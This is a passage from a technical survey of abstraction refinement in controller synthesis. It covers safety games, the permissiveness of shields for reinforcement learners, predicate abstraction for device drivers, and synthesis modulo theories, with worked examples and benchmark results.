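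But the two methods keep different blocks because they choose different splits. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to enter room 1. Rooms 1 and 2 each have a solid spot and a trapdoor, and each room is one block. The robot arrives at the solid spot in room 1, where it can stay forever, and it cannot reach room 2.

The counterexample-guided loop finds a counterstrategy that leads from the corridor through room 1 to the trapdoor. It splits room 1, and the controller wins. In De Alfaro and Roy's algorithm, two undetermined blocks border the losing states, and the algorithm can split either one first. If it starts with room 2, it needs a second split to determine the verdict for the corridor and ends up with a finer model. An implementation can avoid this by splitting only blocks that the play can reach from the start.

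The slide gives a different kind of exception, in which the controller loses. Suppose the slide starts at position 4, so that 4 has its own block and positions 0 to 3, 5 and 6 share another. Both methods first split 6 from the shared block. The counterexample-guided loop then tests a counterstrategy that leads from 4 through the shared block to 6 and on to 7. Focus, the loop's test for genuine counterstrategies, keeps 5 in the shared block and 4 at the root, so the counterstrategy is genuine and the loop stops.

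De Alfaro and Roy's algorithm still has to split off 5 before it can declare 4 losing. The shared block contains the winning positions 0 to 3, so it remains in May, and so does 4, which leads into it. Focus needs one split fewer because it follows individual concrete states through a block, while the estimates can only include or exclude a whole block.

### Hiding variables instead of splitting single blocks

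In a digital circuit, the state consists of bits stored in memory cells called latches. A circuit with 40 latches has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. Variable abstraction hides some latches, so each block contains all states that agree on the visible ones. The program refines the model by making another latch visible, which can split every block in two.

For example, three latches can store the eight positions of the slide in binary. If the only visible latch is the one worth 4, and the model also separates safe from unsafe positions, the blocks are 0 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7. The first pass then proves 0 to 3 winning, whereas the border rule needed three splits. This works well because the steep part begins at a power of two. If it began at 3, the program would need all three latches visible to prove 0, 1 and 2 all winning.

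*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) combines variable abstraction with ideas from de Alfaro and Roy and from Henzinger and colleagues. The program takes a circuit in which the environment sets some of the inputs and the controller sets the others. In each round the controller sees the environment's inputs before it chooses its own. A latch switches on permanently when an error occurs, and the controller has to keep it off.

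The program stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of functions on bits. At first it hides every latch. It distinguishes only the initial state, the states known to be losing, and the states that the play could reach while the environment follows a winning strategy. Each pass then works as follows:

1. Compute the blocks that are certainly losing. If the initial state is among them, the environment wins.
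2. Compute the blocks that may be losing. If the initial state is not among them, the controller wins.
3. In each block that may be losing, keep only the environment inputs that can hold the play among such blocks. Discard all blocks that the play cannot reach from the initial state under these inputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more blocks drop out.
4. On the concrete states, compute which further states let the environment force the play into the certainly losing ones in one round. If there are none, the controller wins.
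5. Otherwise add these states to the known losing ones, make one more latch visible, and start again.

Step 3 handles the robot's second room, which the play cannot reach from the corridor. The step preserves every winning strategy for the environment, because these strategies use only inputs that the program keeps.

Step 4 makes up for a weakness in step 2, where the abstract game requires one controller reply that works for the whole block. The one-block tank would therefore count as possibly losing. The exact computation in step 4 then finds no level from which the environment can force a violation in one round, so the program correctly declares the controller the winner without making any latch visible.

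When the program chooses a latch to make visible, it gives priority to latches whose next value depends on those already visible. The loop always ends, because after as many passes as there are latches, the model is the full circuit.

A shield needs the winning region, so once the loop answers that the controller wins, Brenguier and colleagues compute that region with the ordinary iteration on concrete states. They start from the states that the loop has not proved losing, so the abstract passes leave this iteration fewer states to rule out.

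*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) similarly divides the work between abstract and concrete games. It uses two abstract games to bound the controller's winning region from above and below, and the players' strategies in these games to pick out small parts of the concrete game. It solves those parts in advance and stores the results for the main computation, which works on the concrete game.

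### Whether abstraction paid off on circuits

Brenguier and colleagues tested their program on 534 circuits, 102 of their own and 432 from the organizers of the first reactive synthesis competition. They compared versions with and without abstraction, with a limit of 500 seconds per circuit. The program left fewer than 30 circuits undecided. On the vast majority of circuits, the fastest version was plain iteration on concrete states, without abstraction.

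On a family of circuits with a counter, the versions with abstraction solved more instances within the time limit than the plain ones did. In these circuits, the environment can increase the counter, and the controller has to reset it at the right moment. The number of reachable states is enormous, but the winning strategy is simple.

Brenguier and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results elsewhere. The circuits describe every system at the level of single bits, so the program has no information about which latches belong together. The benchmarks also consist mostly of control logic, and abstraction tends to work better on systems that mainly process data.

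Plain iteration was also a strong competitor to abstraction because of its implementation. To compute a set's predecessors, a program can build one large formula that relates each state to its successors, or it can substitute each latch's update rule directly into the set. Substitution was usually faster. It works well when the formula would be huge and the iteration needs few steps, but over a long iteration, building the formula once can take less time overall. Abstraction would have looked better against a slower version of plain iteration.

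The following year's competition used 250 circuits. Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) report in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* that all the entrants solved games using formulas instead of listing states one by one. One entrant refined its model the way de Alfaro and Roy did.

In one of the new benchmark families, the task is to synthesize a driver for a hard disk controller. The disk's registers hold control bits, which start operations, and data such as the number of sectors to write. Much of this data does not affect whether the driver is correct. The family includes a version with all the data and three versions with progressively less, which its designers made by deleting variables or giving them fewer bits. They used their knowledge of the device to do by hand what AbsSynthe tries to do automatically from the circuit alone.

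Another new family comes from hardware verification, and its largest circuits have more than 40,000 latches and 200,000 logic gates. A year earlier, Brenguier and colleagues had described their program as able to handle several tens of latches and a few hundred gates.

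## How many safe actions refinement gives back

Brenguier and colleagues measured how many circuits their program solved and how fast. For a learner behind a shield, the relevant measure is how many safe actions remain available, because a program can solve a game correctly and still produce a shield that forbids many of them.

### Two losses and a measure for each

Let W be the true winning region and M the set of concrete states in must-winning blocks. A shield loses safe actions in two ways:

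- **State loss.** Some winning states lie outside M, so the shield keeps the play away from them. Coverage, |M| / |W|, measures how much of the winning region the program has proved.
- **Action loss.** At a state inside M, the shield forbids an action that is in fact safe, meaning that all of the environment's replies lead into W.

Permissiveness, which reflects both losses, is the number of state-action pairs the shield permits divided by the number of safe pairs in the exact game. For continuous states, areas or volumes replace the counts.

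The slide from the previous section shows both losses. Its winning region is positions 0 to 3, with seven safe pairs: "stay" at all four positions and "advance" at 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the starting position, 0, has its own block and positions 1 to 6 share another. The first pass proves only position 0 winning, so coverage is 1/4. The state loss removes the five pairs at positions 1 to 3. The shield also forbids "advance" at 0, because it leads to a position not yet proved winning. Of the seven safe pairs, only "stay" at 0 is left.

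The exact shield built from W has a permissiveness of 1. According to *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), a maximally permissive winning strategy yields both types of shield, those placed before the learner and those placed after it.

Counting state-action pairs gives every state equal weight, although a learner may spend nearly all its time in a few of them. Some experiments therefore report the reward a learner earns with the shield in place. Reward is a more relevant measure for the learner, but it also depends on the task and training.

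### A winning model that still forbids safe actions

One abstraction divides the tank's nine safe levels into the blocks 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. From the low block, "on" is safe because it leads to a level between 2 and 5, but "off" could empty the tank from level 1. Both actions are safe from the middle block. From the high block, "off" is safe, but "on" could overflow the tank from level 8 or 9. All three blocks are winning, so coverage is 1.

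A shield that stores one list of actions per block permits 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 of the 15 safe pairs. It forbids "off" at levels 2 and 3 because "off" is unsafe at level 1, and it forbids "on" at level 7 because "on" is unsafe at levels 8 and 9.

More running time would not recover these three pairs. The controller wins the simplified game at the first attempt, so the environment has no counterstrategy and the loop of Henzinger and colleagues has nothing to split. De Alfaro and Roy's algorithm also stops, because it finds no undetermined block. Refinement from a single block reached all 15 pairs because the controller lost that initial game, and the environment's counterstrategy showed where each action becomes dangerous.

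| Blocks | Safe pairs permitted by a list per block |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 of 15 |
| 1 to 4, 5 to 9 | 9 of 15 |
| 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 | 12 of 15 |
| 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6, 7 to 9 | 13 of 15 |
| 1, 2 to 7, 8 to 9 | 15 of 15 |

The number of safe actions an abstraction permits depends more on where its block boundaries fall than on how many blocks it has. A partition with four poorly placed blocks can permit fewer actions than one with three well-placed blocks.

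### Checking successors instead of storing lists

A shield doesn't need lists if it knows M and can compute where an action leads. It permits an action exactly when every possible next state lies in M. For the tank, M is levels 1 to 9. At level 2, "off" leads to 1 or 2, so the shield permits it. The shield permits all 15 pairs with any of the partitions in the table. Even the single block works if the program computes M with exact predecessors, as de Alfaro and Roy do. At every state in M, the shield permits at least one action, because the controller can always keep the play in M.

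This requires extra work at run time. Each time it checks an action, the shield for a system governed by differential equations would have to bound all the states that the system might reach before the next decision. A list of actions needs only a lookup, which is why shields for small embedded devices tend to use one.

The check cannot make up for state loss, and it removes all action loss only once M equals W.

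### Why refinement never takes a safe action back

Suppose a program computes M and then splits some blocks. Each new block inside M is part of an old winning block, and the controller can still force the play from every state in it into M, because the concrete game has not changed. So M satisfies the condition for must-winning blocks in the new model too. The new estimate is the largest set that satisfies this condition, so it contains M.

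The same reasoning applies to the lists. An action that keeps every state of a block inside M also keeps every state of each part of that block inside the new, larger M. So neither coverage nor permissiveness can fall, and the program can stop refining at any point and still have a safe shield.

This argument needs two conditions. Each new block must be part of an old one, and the program's estimate of where an action leads must not become looser as blocks shrink. A regular 30 by 30 grid has more cells than a 20 by 20 grid but cuts the space in different places, so the argument does not show that the 30 by 30 grid is at least as permissive. A 40 by 40 grid splits every cell of the 20 by 20 grid, and the guarantee holds for it.

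With exact predecessors, M equals W once no block mixes winning and losing states, because W is then a union of blocks and the controller can keep the play in W from each of them. A shield with lists permits every safe state-action pair only if all the states in each block have the same safe actions, which is a stronger condition.

The smallest model with that property groups states by their safe actions. For the tank, these groups are the three blocks in the last row of the table. For the slide, they are positions 0 to 2, position 3, positions 4 to 6, and position 7.

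### When to stop, and what continuing costs

By default, both refinement methods stop once they have an answer for the starting state. On the slide, they stop in the first pass, when only one of the seven pairs is permitted. Continuing takes three splits, which remove positions 6, 5 and 4 from the shared block. M then grows in one step from position 0 alone to positions 0 through 3. A list per block now permits five of the seven pairs, because positions 1 to 3 still share a block and "advance" is unsafe at 3, so the list also excludes it at 1 and 2. A successor check permits all seven.

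Progress between the two ends can be very uneven. If the steep part had a hundred positions, the first 99 splits would leave the shield unchanged, and the hundredth would raise coverage from 1/4 to 1.

While W is unknown, a designer can still calculate a lower bound on coverage. W lies between M and the set of states in may-winning blocks, so coverage is at least the size of M divided by the size of that larger set. On the slide, this bound starts at 1/7, rises to 1/6 and then 1/5 as blocks are split, and ends at 1. A designer could stop refining once the bound passes, say, 95 per cent, instead of waiting for a verdict on every block.

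Recovering the safe actions still missing from the lists takes a different splitting rule. The program looks for a winning block in which some action is sure to stay in M from some states but not from others, and separates the two groups of states. On the tank with three equal blocks, this splits level 1 from the rest of the low block and level 7 from the rest of the high block. The resulting five blocks permit all 15 pairs. Three of them, covering levels 2 to 7, have identical lists, so a program can merge them into one afterwards without losing any of the pairs.

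*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), which builds shields for rules about numbers, reports that developers usually do not compute the most permissive shield, for efficiency. The program may find only some of the controller's valid responses, or the computation of the winning region may not terminate. In the paper's example, a shield computed without one group of responses rejects an output of 2 after an input of 0, although the rules allow that output. The most intrusive shield is always computable.

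### Fine cells only where coarse ones fail

For systems with continuous states, designers usually divide the state space into a regular grid and solve the game on its cells. Halving the width of the cells in n dimensions multiplies their number by 2ⁿ, so a uniformly fine grid soon takes too much computation. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids, called layers, over the same space. Each layer has cells twice as wide as those in the next finer layer, and its controller holds each action for twice as long.

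Their algorithm works in rounds and keeps a record, at the finest resolution, of the region that may still be safe:

1. In the coarsest layer, keep every cell that has an action leading only into the recorded region.
2. Pass to the next finer layer. Compute moves only for cells that the coarser layers could not keep, and test those cells in the same way. Repeat this down to the finest layer.
3. Discard whatever no layer could keep. If the region has shrunk, begin another round with the coarsest layer. Otherwise stop.

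An earlier algorithm by the same group finished the iteration in one layer before starting the next, so it could use a coarse cell only if coarse cells alone were enough to contain the play forever. The new version treats a cluster of fine cells next to an obstacle as safe in the next round, so the coarse cells around it can rely on it. On a test system that moves in circles between obstacles, the coarsest cells covered almost all of the controller domain, and the new version ran twice as fast.

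Hsu and colleagues prove that the combined controller works on at least all the states that the finest layer alone would cover. The proof relies on the condition given above, that the estimated successors of a smaller set lie within those of a larger one. The controller guarantees safety only at the moments when it samples the state, which are further apart in coarser layers.

Hsu and colleagues' main safety test is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage, with two state variables. At the finest resolution, the safe set has 800 × 800 cells, or 640,000. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the safe set, although a cell in the coarsest layer is as large as 1,024 of the finest cells. In their plotted run times, the lazy algorithm was significantly faster than both the earlier algorithm and a standard single-grid tool with many layers, and slightly slower than the tool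 with one. They show the controller's domain as a picture and do not count its cells.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) reports exact times for a harder task, in which a simulated vehicle must reach a target as well as avoid obstacles. Synthesis took 3,408 seconds with the finest grid alone, 2,701 seconds with several layers computed in full, and 609 seconds with the lazy version. The lazy version was faster almost entirely because it computed fewer moves. With 20 obstacles, it had to compute the whole finest layer anyway and was slightly slower than the non-lazy version. The lazy method saves time when most states are far from any danger.

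These results do not carry over to permissiveness. Hsu and colleagues choose a single input for each cell, which is enough for a controller but leaves no set of permitted actions to count. If a designer turned the result into a shield with a list of actions per cell, the algorithm's laziness would lose safe actions, as the equal blocks of the tank do. Once the algorithm finds one safe action for a coarse cell, it never explores the finer cells inside, where other actions might also be safe.

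### Merging cells and moving their boundaries

Another way to get a compact shield is to solve the game on a fine grid first and merge cells later. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes when they permit the same actions, so the merged shield permits exactly the same actions as the original. The tool reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes for a ball that a player has to keep bouncing, 136,800 to 571 for a boost converter, and 168 to 24 for a small water tank.

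Merging saves memory but not solving time. Solving the ball took 218 seconds, and merging took another 53. The program needs the fine grid because a coarser one gives a less permissive shield for the ball, or one with no safe actions. Refinement is meant to avoid computing the fine grid, while merging still computes it and then removes only the redundancy.

Some of a shield's restrictions come from the specification, so splitting cells would not remove them. For example, the ball's speed and height have no obvious upper limit, so the designer has to choose bounds for the grid. The shield forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast if leaving these bounds counts as unsafe, but is more permissive if leaving them counts as safe.

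A permissive shield is also of little use if it permits unsafe actions. Brorholt and colleagues find the moves between cells by simulating sample points, because computing them exactly is impossible in general for the systems their tool accepts. A missed move can make a dangerous action look safe and so raise the count of permitted pairs, so they test the finished shields statistically. A controller trained with the ball's shield in place produced no unsafe runs in 10,000, which puts the risk per run below about 0.05 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Their tables report solving times and sizes but not the number of actions permitted.

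Changing the coordinates moves the cell boundaries without adding cells. For example, a point that circles an obstacle at the centre of a plane can never hit it. On a coarse square grid, nearly every cell next to the obstacle contains a point that moves into a cell touching the obstacle, so the program discards those cells, then their neighbours, and finally all of them. In polar coordinates, the grid lines are circles around the centre, and the point always stays between the same two. The program then discards only the cells that touch the obstacle.

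Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, tried this on three systems: a satellite collecting targets between obstacles, the bouncing ball, and a pole balanced on a cart. For the pole, a 20-by-20 grid in the original coordinates gave a shield with no safe state, while the same number of cells in adapted coordinates gave a working one. For the ball, solving time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

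They also trained learners with the shields in place. The table gives the results over 1,000 runs for learners that used the original coordinates. The satellite's figure is a reward, so higher is better; the other two are costs.

| System | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
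| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

With the satellite's original shield, the learner earned 30 per cent less reward than it did without a shield. That shield treats a large area around the central obstacle as losing, although moving ahead or outward is safe there, and the learner probably could not reach targets in that area. Excluding safe states in this way would be expected to lower the reward.

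The figures are weaker evidence about permissiveness, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes so that the two shields for each system looked alike when plotted, and they do not count permitted pairs. They report one value per setting, without the spread between training runs, so the small differences for the ball may be due to chance.

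## Building the abstract game from predicates

The number of safe actions a shield permits depends largely on where its block boundaries fall. A grid puts them at regular intervals, whereas predicates can put them anywhere. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state, and a block contains all states that give the same answers. For the tank, the predicates "level is at most 1" and "level is at least 8" produce three blocks (level 1, levels 2 to 7, and levels 8 to 9), and the resulting shield permits all 15 safe pairs. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ blocks. The tank has three rather than four because no level is both at most 1 and at least 8.

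A predicate can also compare two variables. A single predicate can record whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, whereas variable abstraction, which hides some of the state's bits, must keep all 64 bits visible to capture this.

### A small game with 2⁹⁷ states

In *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis* (2014), Walker and Ryzhyk describe their algorithm as the first practical one of this kind for two-player games. They built it to generate device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. In the game, the driver is the controller and the device is the environment.

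In their example, the driver has to store a requested value, req, in the device's memory, mem. It can reach the memory only through a data register, dat. All three are 32-bit numbers, and a flag, bsy, shows whether the device is busy. When the device is idle, the driver chooses a value, val, and writes it to dat, which makes the device busy. The device then copies dat into mem and becomes idle again. The driver wins once mem equals req, and it can ensure this by writing req to dat in its first turn.

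The driver has to reach a target here, so the proved-winning region starts with the target and grows. The same method suits safety games, where the environment tries to reach a target, an unsafe state.

The game's state consists of three 32-bit numbers and a flag, which make 97 bits, so there are 2⁹⁷ states. De Alfaro and Roy's algorithm computes predecessors exactly on the concrete game and then rounds them to blocks. On the driver's turn, a state belongs to the predecessor of a set if at least one of the 2³² values the driver can write leads into the set. The program has to compute this for all states at once, using a formula that describes the entire device. This can be infeasible for real devices with hundreds or thousands of bits. Walker and Ryzhyk instead use approximations that are easier to compute, and refine them only where they affect the outcome.

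### Abstract moves by substitution

To find out how a predicate changes in one round, the program replaces each variable in it with that variable's update rule. For req = mem this gives

(req = mem) afterwards ⇔ (bsy and req = dat) or (not bsy and req = mem).

If the device is busy, it copies dat into mem, so mem will equal req exactly when dat does now. Otherwise mem stays the same. This step only rewrites formulas and requires no search through states. The result contains a new predicate, req = dat, whose own update is

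(req = dat) afterwards ⇔ (bsy and req = dat) or (not bsy and val = req).

The algorithm sorts predicates into three kinds:

- **State predicates** define the blocks.
- **Untracked predicates** also concern the state, but they do not define blocks. They divide each block into sub-blocks that the abstract game does not distinguish.
- **Label predicates** involve a player's action. The predicate val = req sorts the 2³² possible writes into two abstract actions, writing the requested value and writing anything else.

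The abstract game is imprecise because it does not record the truth values of untracked predicates and may include abstract actions that the player cannot take. For example, if there is a second label predicate, val = 5, the abstract action for which both label predicates are true is available only when req is 5.

The program therefore keeps two lists of combinations. Each combination consists of a block, a set of answers to the untracked predicates, and an abstract action. The "possible" list starts with every combination, and the program removes those it rules out. The "certain" list starts empty, and the program adds a combination once it has proved that the action is available in every concrete state of the sub-block.

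To underestimate the controller's winning region, the program lets the environment choose the untracked answers. The controller may use only actions that are certain to be available, while the environment may use any that might be. To overestimate the region, the program lets the controller choose the untracked answers and swaps the two players' rules for actions. The concrete winning region lies between the two estimates, as it does with de Alfaro and Roy's exact predecessors, though the gap between the estimates may be wider.

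### Sharpening availability before splitting blocks

Each pass of the loop solves the abstract game twice, to get an underestimate and an overestimate of the states from which the controller wins. The loop stops if every starting state is in the underestimate, or if any starting state is outside the overestimate. Otherwise it refines the game in one of two ways.

**Sharpening availability.** The program looks for an action that may be available, but is not certain to be, and would take the controller into the proved-winning region. It also looks for uncertain actions that the environment could use to keep the play out of that region. It picks one combination of these actions and uses a solver to check whether any concrete state and action satisfy all its conditions.

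If no concrete values satisfy a combination of conditions, the combination is spurious. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a contradictory subset of the conditions, and the program removes every combination that contains it. For example, val = req, val = 5 and req ≠ 5 contradict each other whether or not req = dat, req = mem and bsy hold, so one query removes eight combinations.

If some state and action satisfy the conditions, the program uses quantifier elimination to compute exactly when the action is available. Quantifier elimination turns a statement such as "some val equals both req and 5" into one without val, here req = 5. The program adds the action to the certain list for states that meet the computed condition. If that condition contains a new predicate, the program treats the predicate as untracked.

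**Promoting a predicate.** The program sharpens availability first, because this adds no blocks. When no availability question remains at the border of the winning region, each sub-block there is either definitely one step from winning or definitely not. The program then promotes some untracked predicates to state predicates, so that at least one new block becomes winning. It promotes as few as it can, because each promotion can double the number of blocks.

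In the example, the program takes its first state predicates, req = mem and bsy, from the target and the rule for whose turn it is. Blocks with req = mem are winning. If the device is busy and req ≠ mem, the next state depends on the untracked predicate req = dat, so the program promotes it to a state predicate. Substitution then introduces the label predicate val = req.

Busy blocks with req = dat are now winning. On the driver's turn, writing the requested value leads into one of them. To prove that the driver can always write that value, the program eliminates val from "some val equals req" and gets a condition that is always true. All eight blocks are then winning, including those in which the device is about to copy a wrong value, because the driver can correct it afterwards. The program has solved a game with 2⁹⁷ states using three state predicates and one label predicate.

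The loop always ends for numbers of fixed width, since a finite state space allows only finitely many refinements.

### Results on eight device drivers

Walker and Ryzhyk built the algorithm into Termite, a tool that generates drivers in C, and ran it on models of real devices. The table gives the size of each game, the final number of state predicates, and the run time on a laptop.

| Device | Bits of concrete state | State predicates | Seconds |
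|---|---|---|---|
| IDE hard disk | 952 | 31 | 71 |
| Real-time clock | 624 | 25 | 74 |
| UART serial controller, version 1 | 335 | 33 | 309 |
| UART serial controller, version 2 | 896 | 58 | 603 |
| I2C bus controller, version 1 | 458 | 24 | 39 |
| I2C bus controller, version 2 | 222 | 24 | 43 |
| SPI bus controller | 644 | 31 | 14 |
| Webcam | 75,908 | 30 | 190 |

They also implemented de Alfaro and Roy's algorithm with variable abstraction in the same tool, but it did not finish any of the eight games within two hours. On simplified versions of two of the games, with 46 and 64 bits of state, it took 865 and 1,151 seconds, while the predicate version took 1 and 10 seconds.

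Run time had little to do with the number of bits. The webcam has about 80 times as many bits as any other device, but its final model has only 30 state predicates, and it took less time to solve than either UART controller, both of which have fewer than 1,000 bits. The game with the most predicates took the longest to solve.

Drivers are probably a favourable case because they mostly copy and compare values, which a few equalities describe well. A system whose safety depends on arithmetic, such as braking distances, may need many more predicates. The experiments also tested only whether the driver can win. A driver needs only one winning strategy, so Walker and Ryzhyk had no reason to count how many winning actions their models preserve.

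### Computing the abstraction once, in advance

For some numeric games, a program can compute an exact finite game at the outset and never refine it. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) does this for games in which the environment chooses numbers in each round and the controller answers with numbers. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "in the next round", extended with comparisons between numbers.

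Two rules from the shield paper discussed below illustrate the construction. The environment picks an integer x, and the controller then picks an integer y.

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, y must be at most x.

The controller can satisfy both by always answering 10. The rules contain three conditions: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. Replacing each with an independent yes-or-no variable would give the controller too much power, because it could then claim y > 9 and y ≤ x even when x is 3. The program has to work out which combinations are possible for each x:

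| Input x | Combinations the controller can achieve |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x; y ≤ 9 and y > x |
| 9 | y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x |
| 10 or more | y > 9 and y ≤ x; y > 9 and y > x; y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x |

In the finite game, the environment chooses a row and the controller chooses a combination from it. Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the controller wins this game exactly when it wins the original one. A standard tool for games without numbers can solve the finite game. The winner can also depend on whether the variables are integers or real numbers. If the second rule required y to be less than x, the environment could play 9 and then 10, and no integer lies strictly between them. With real numbers, the controller could answer 9.5.

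The method needs no loop because it carries no number from one round to the next. The controller can remember whether an earlier x was below 10, but not its value. In the driver game, by contrast, req stays in memory while the play continues. The tank's level also carries over, so this logic cannot express that the next level is the current one plus 2 minus the draw. A designer could write the rule "keep the pump off at level 8 or above", but the method could not derive it from the tank's behaviour.

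Finding the rows takes the most computation. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, and any set of them might be a row, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) candidates. Three conditions give 256 candidates, four give 65,536, and five give more than four billion. For each candidate, a solver has to check whether some x allows exactly those combinations.

Rodríguez and Sánchez skip most candidates in two ways. When a candidate is impossible, the program looks for a smaller part that is also impossible and discards every candidate containing that part. When a candidate is possible, the program discards all candidates that offer the controller the same combinations and more, because the environment gains nothing by playing them. In the example, once the program finds the row for 9, it can skip the row for 8 or less. On a test with six conditions, this took about 14,700 queries instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

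Abstraction time still rises quickly. The hardest example, a group of 12 conditions from a train specification, took 6,571 seconds to abstract. Solving the resulting finite games took less than 7 seconds in every test.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez replaced this exhaustive search with a refinement loop in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2025). The program starts with independent yes-or-no variables, solves the game, and checks each move in the winner's strategy for arithmetic contradictions. If it finds impossible moves, it adds constraints to exclude them and solves the game again. This took 1 second for the 12 conditions that had previously taken 6,571 seconds.

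In all 25 tests on such rules, the loop took 1 or 2 seconds, while the older method timed out after 12 hours on eight of them. All eight combine several groups of conditions. The older method can process these groups separately if they share no variables, so the results for single groups are a fairer comparison.

The fast loop is less suitable for shields than the exact table. It checks only the moves in the strategy it finds, so unlike the exact table, it can leave impossible responses elsewhere in the finite game. A shield that permitted every winning move in that game could let the play reach a state where the only winning response is arithmetically impossible.

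Rodríguez and colleagues also extend the logic so that conditions can refer to values from the previous round, as the tank requires. No algorithm can solve every game of that kind, but theirs always terminates if the numbers have a fixed range.

### Shields for rules about numbers

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* uses the exact table to build shields for learners with numeric outputs. In each round, the shield finds the row for the current x and determines which combination the learner's y achieves. If that combination is permitted, the shield keeps y. Otherwise, a component called the provider computes a replacement that achieves a permitted combination.

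The shield can use a single winning strategy or the whole winning region. With a single strategy, it accepts only outputs that achieve the combination the strategy has chosen. This would determine every output in a game without numbers, but here the learner keeps some freedom because many numbers achieve the same combination. With the winning region, the shield accepts every combination from which the controller can still win.

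The paper traces five rounds, and the learner breaks a rule only in the fifth. The last two columns show what each kind of shield outputs if the single strategy is "always answer 10" and the provider picks the permitted number closest to the learner's.

| Round | Input x | Learner's output | Shield from winning region | Shield from one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
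| 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In round 5, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10. Only 10 satisfies both rules, so both shields must intervene. In rounds 1 and 2, the shield from one strategy replaces harmless outputs because the strategy allows only "y > 9 and y ≤ x" and the learner's numbers are below 10. The winning region takes longer to compute, and the computation may not finish for rules that require something to happen eventually.

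Skipping rows also makes a shield stricter. In the previous section's example, it makes the shield reject an output of 2 after an input of 0. Without the row for 8 or less, the program treats 0 as if it were 9. No integer is both at most 9 and above 9, so the combination "y ≤ 9 and y > x" is missing, and the shield replaces 2 with a number such as −1. A designer who wants the most permissive shield has to compute every row.

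By default, the provider may return any number that achieves the permitted combination, however far it is from the learner's. If the output has to be above 5 and the learner proposes 4, both 6 and 6,000 qualify. The designer can ask the solver for the closest permitted number, since a shield should change outputs as little as possible. This request does not affect safety, because the solver treats closeness as a preference and the rules as requirements.

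The paper compares its shields with a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues on that method's 13 specifications. Computing the final number took 0.157 milliseconds on average, against 0.557 for the older method. Asking for the closest number raised the average to about 0.171 milliseconds. Checking the combination and choosing a permitted one took less than half as long as the older method took for the check alone. The experiments measured only speed, not how often the shields intervened or how a learner performed behind them.

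Calling a solver in every round is a problem on small embedded devices because the solver may take too long and may return different numbers for the same question. In *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) avoid this by computing in advance, for each row and combination, a function that takes x and returns a suitable y. For inputs of 10 or more and the combination "y > 9 and y ≤ x", the function could always return 10.

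## Finding new predicates by interpolation

The exact table of Rodríguez and Sánchez uses only the conditions that appear in the rules. These may not be enough when a number carries over from one round to the next. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2021) gives a small example. A controller has to keep a whole number x between 0 and 99. In each round the environment picks a whole number i from 0 to 4, and the controller either adds i to x or subtracts it. One correct controller subtracts i whenever the result is at least 0 and adds it otherwise. The conditions in the rules test only whether x and i are in range, so they do not distinguish x = 0 from x = 99, and a program that solves the game has to find a new predicate itself.

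### A loop around a synthesis tool

Maderbacher and Bloem leave the game-solving to an existing synthesis tool. The tool takes rules in temporal logic over yes-or-no variables and returns a strategy for whichever player wins. It cannot handle numbers, so their program first translates the rules:

- Each condition on numbers, such as x ≥ 0, becomes a yes-or-no variable that the environment sets.
- Each update that the controller may choose, such as "add i to x", becomes a yes-or-no variable that the controller sets.

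The environment is stronger in the translated game because it can set the conditions to values that contradict each other or the controller's updates. A controller the tool finds therefore also wins the real game, but a counterstrategy may be spurious. The program checks each counterstrategy against the arithmetic and, if it finds contradictions, adds facts that rule them out and calls the tool again.

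In the worked example, x must stay between 0 and 9, the environment picks i from 0 to 4, and the controller either subtracts 1 from x or adds i to it.

| Call | Mistake in the counterstrategy | Fact that the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is below 0 and at least 10 at once | Every number is at least 0 or below 10 |
| 2 | Subtracting 1 takes x from below 10 to 10 or more | Subtracting 1 from a number below 10 leaves it below 10 |
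| 3 | Adding i takes x from 0 or more to below 0 | Adding i to a number of at least 0 leaves it at least 0 |
| 4 | Subtracting 1 always takes x below 0 | Subtracting 1 from a number of at least 1 leaves it at least 0 |
| 5 | Adding i takes x from 0 to 10 or more | Adding i to 0 gives a number below 10 |

On the sixth call the tool finds a controller, which subtracts 1 if x is at least 1 and adds i otherwise.

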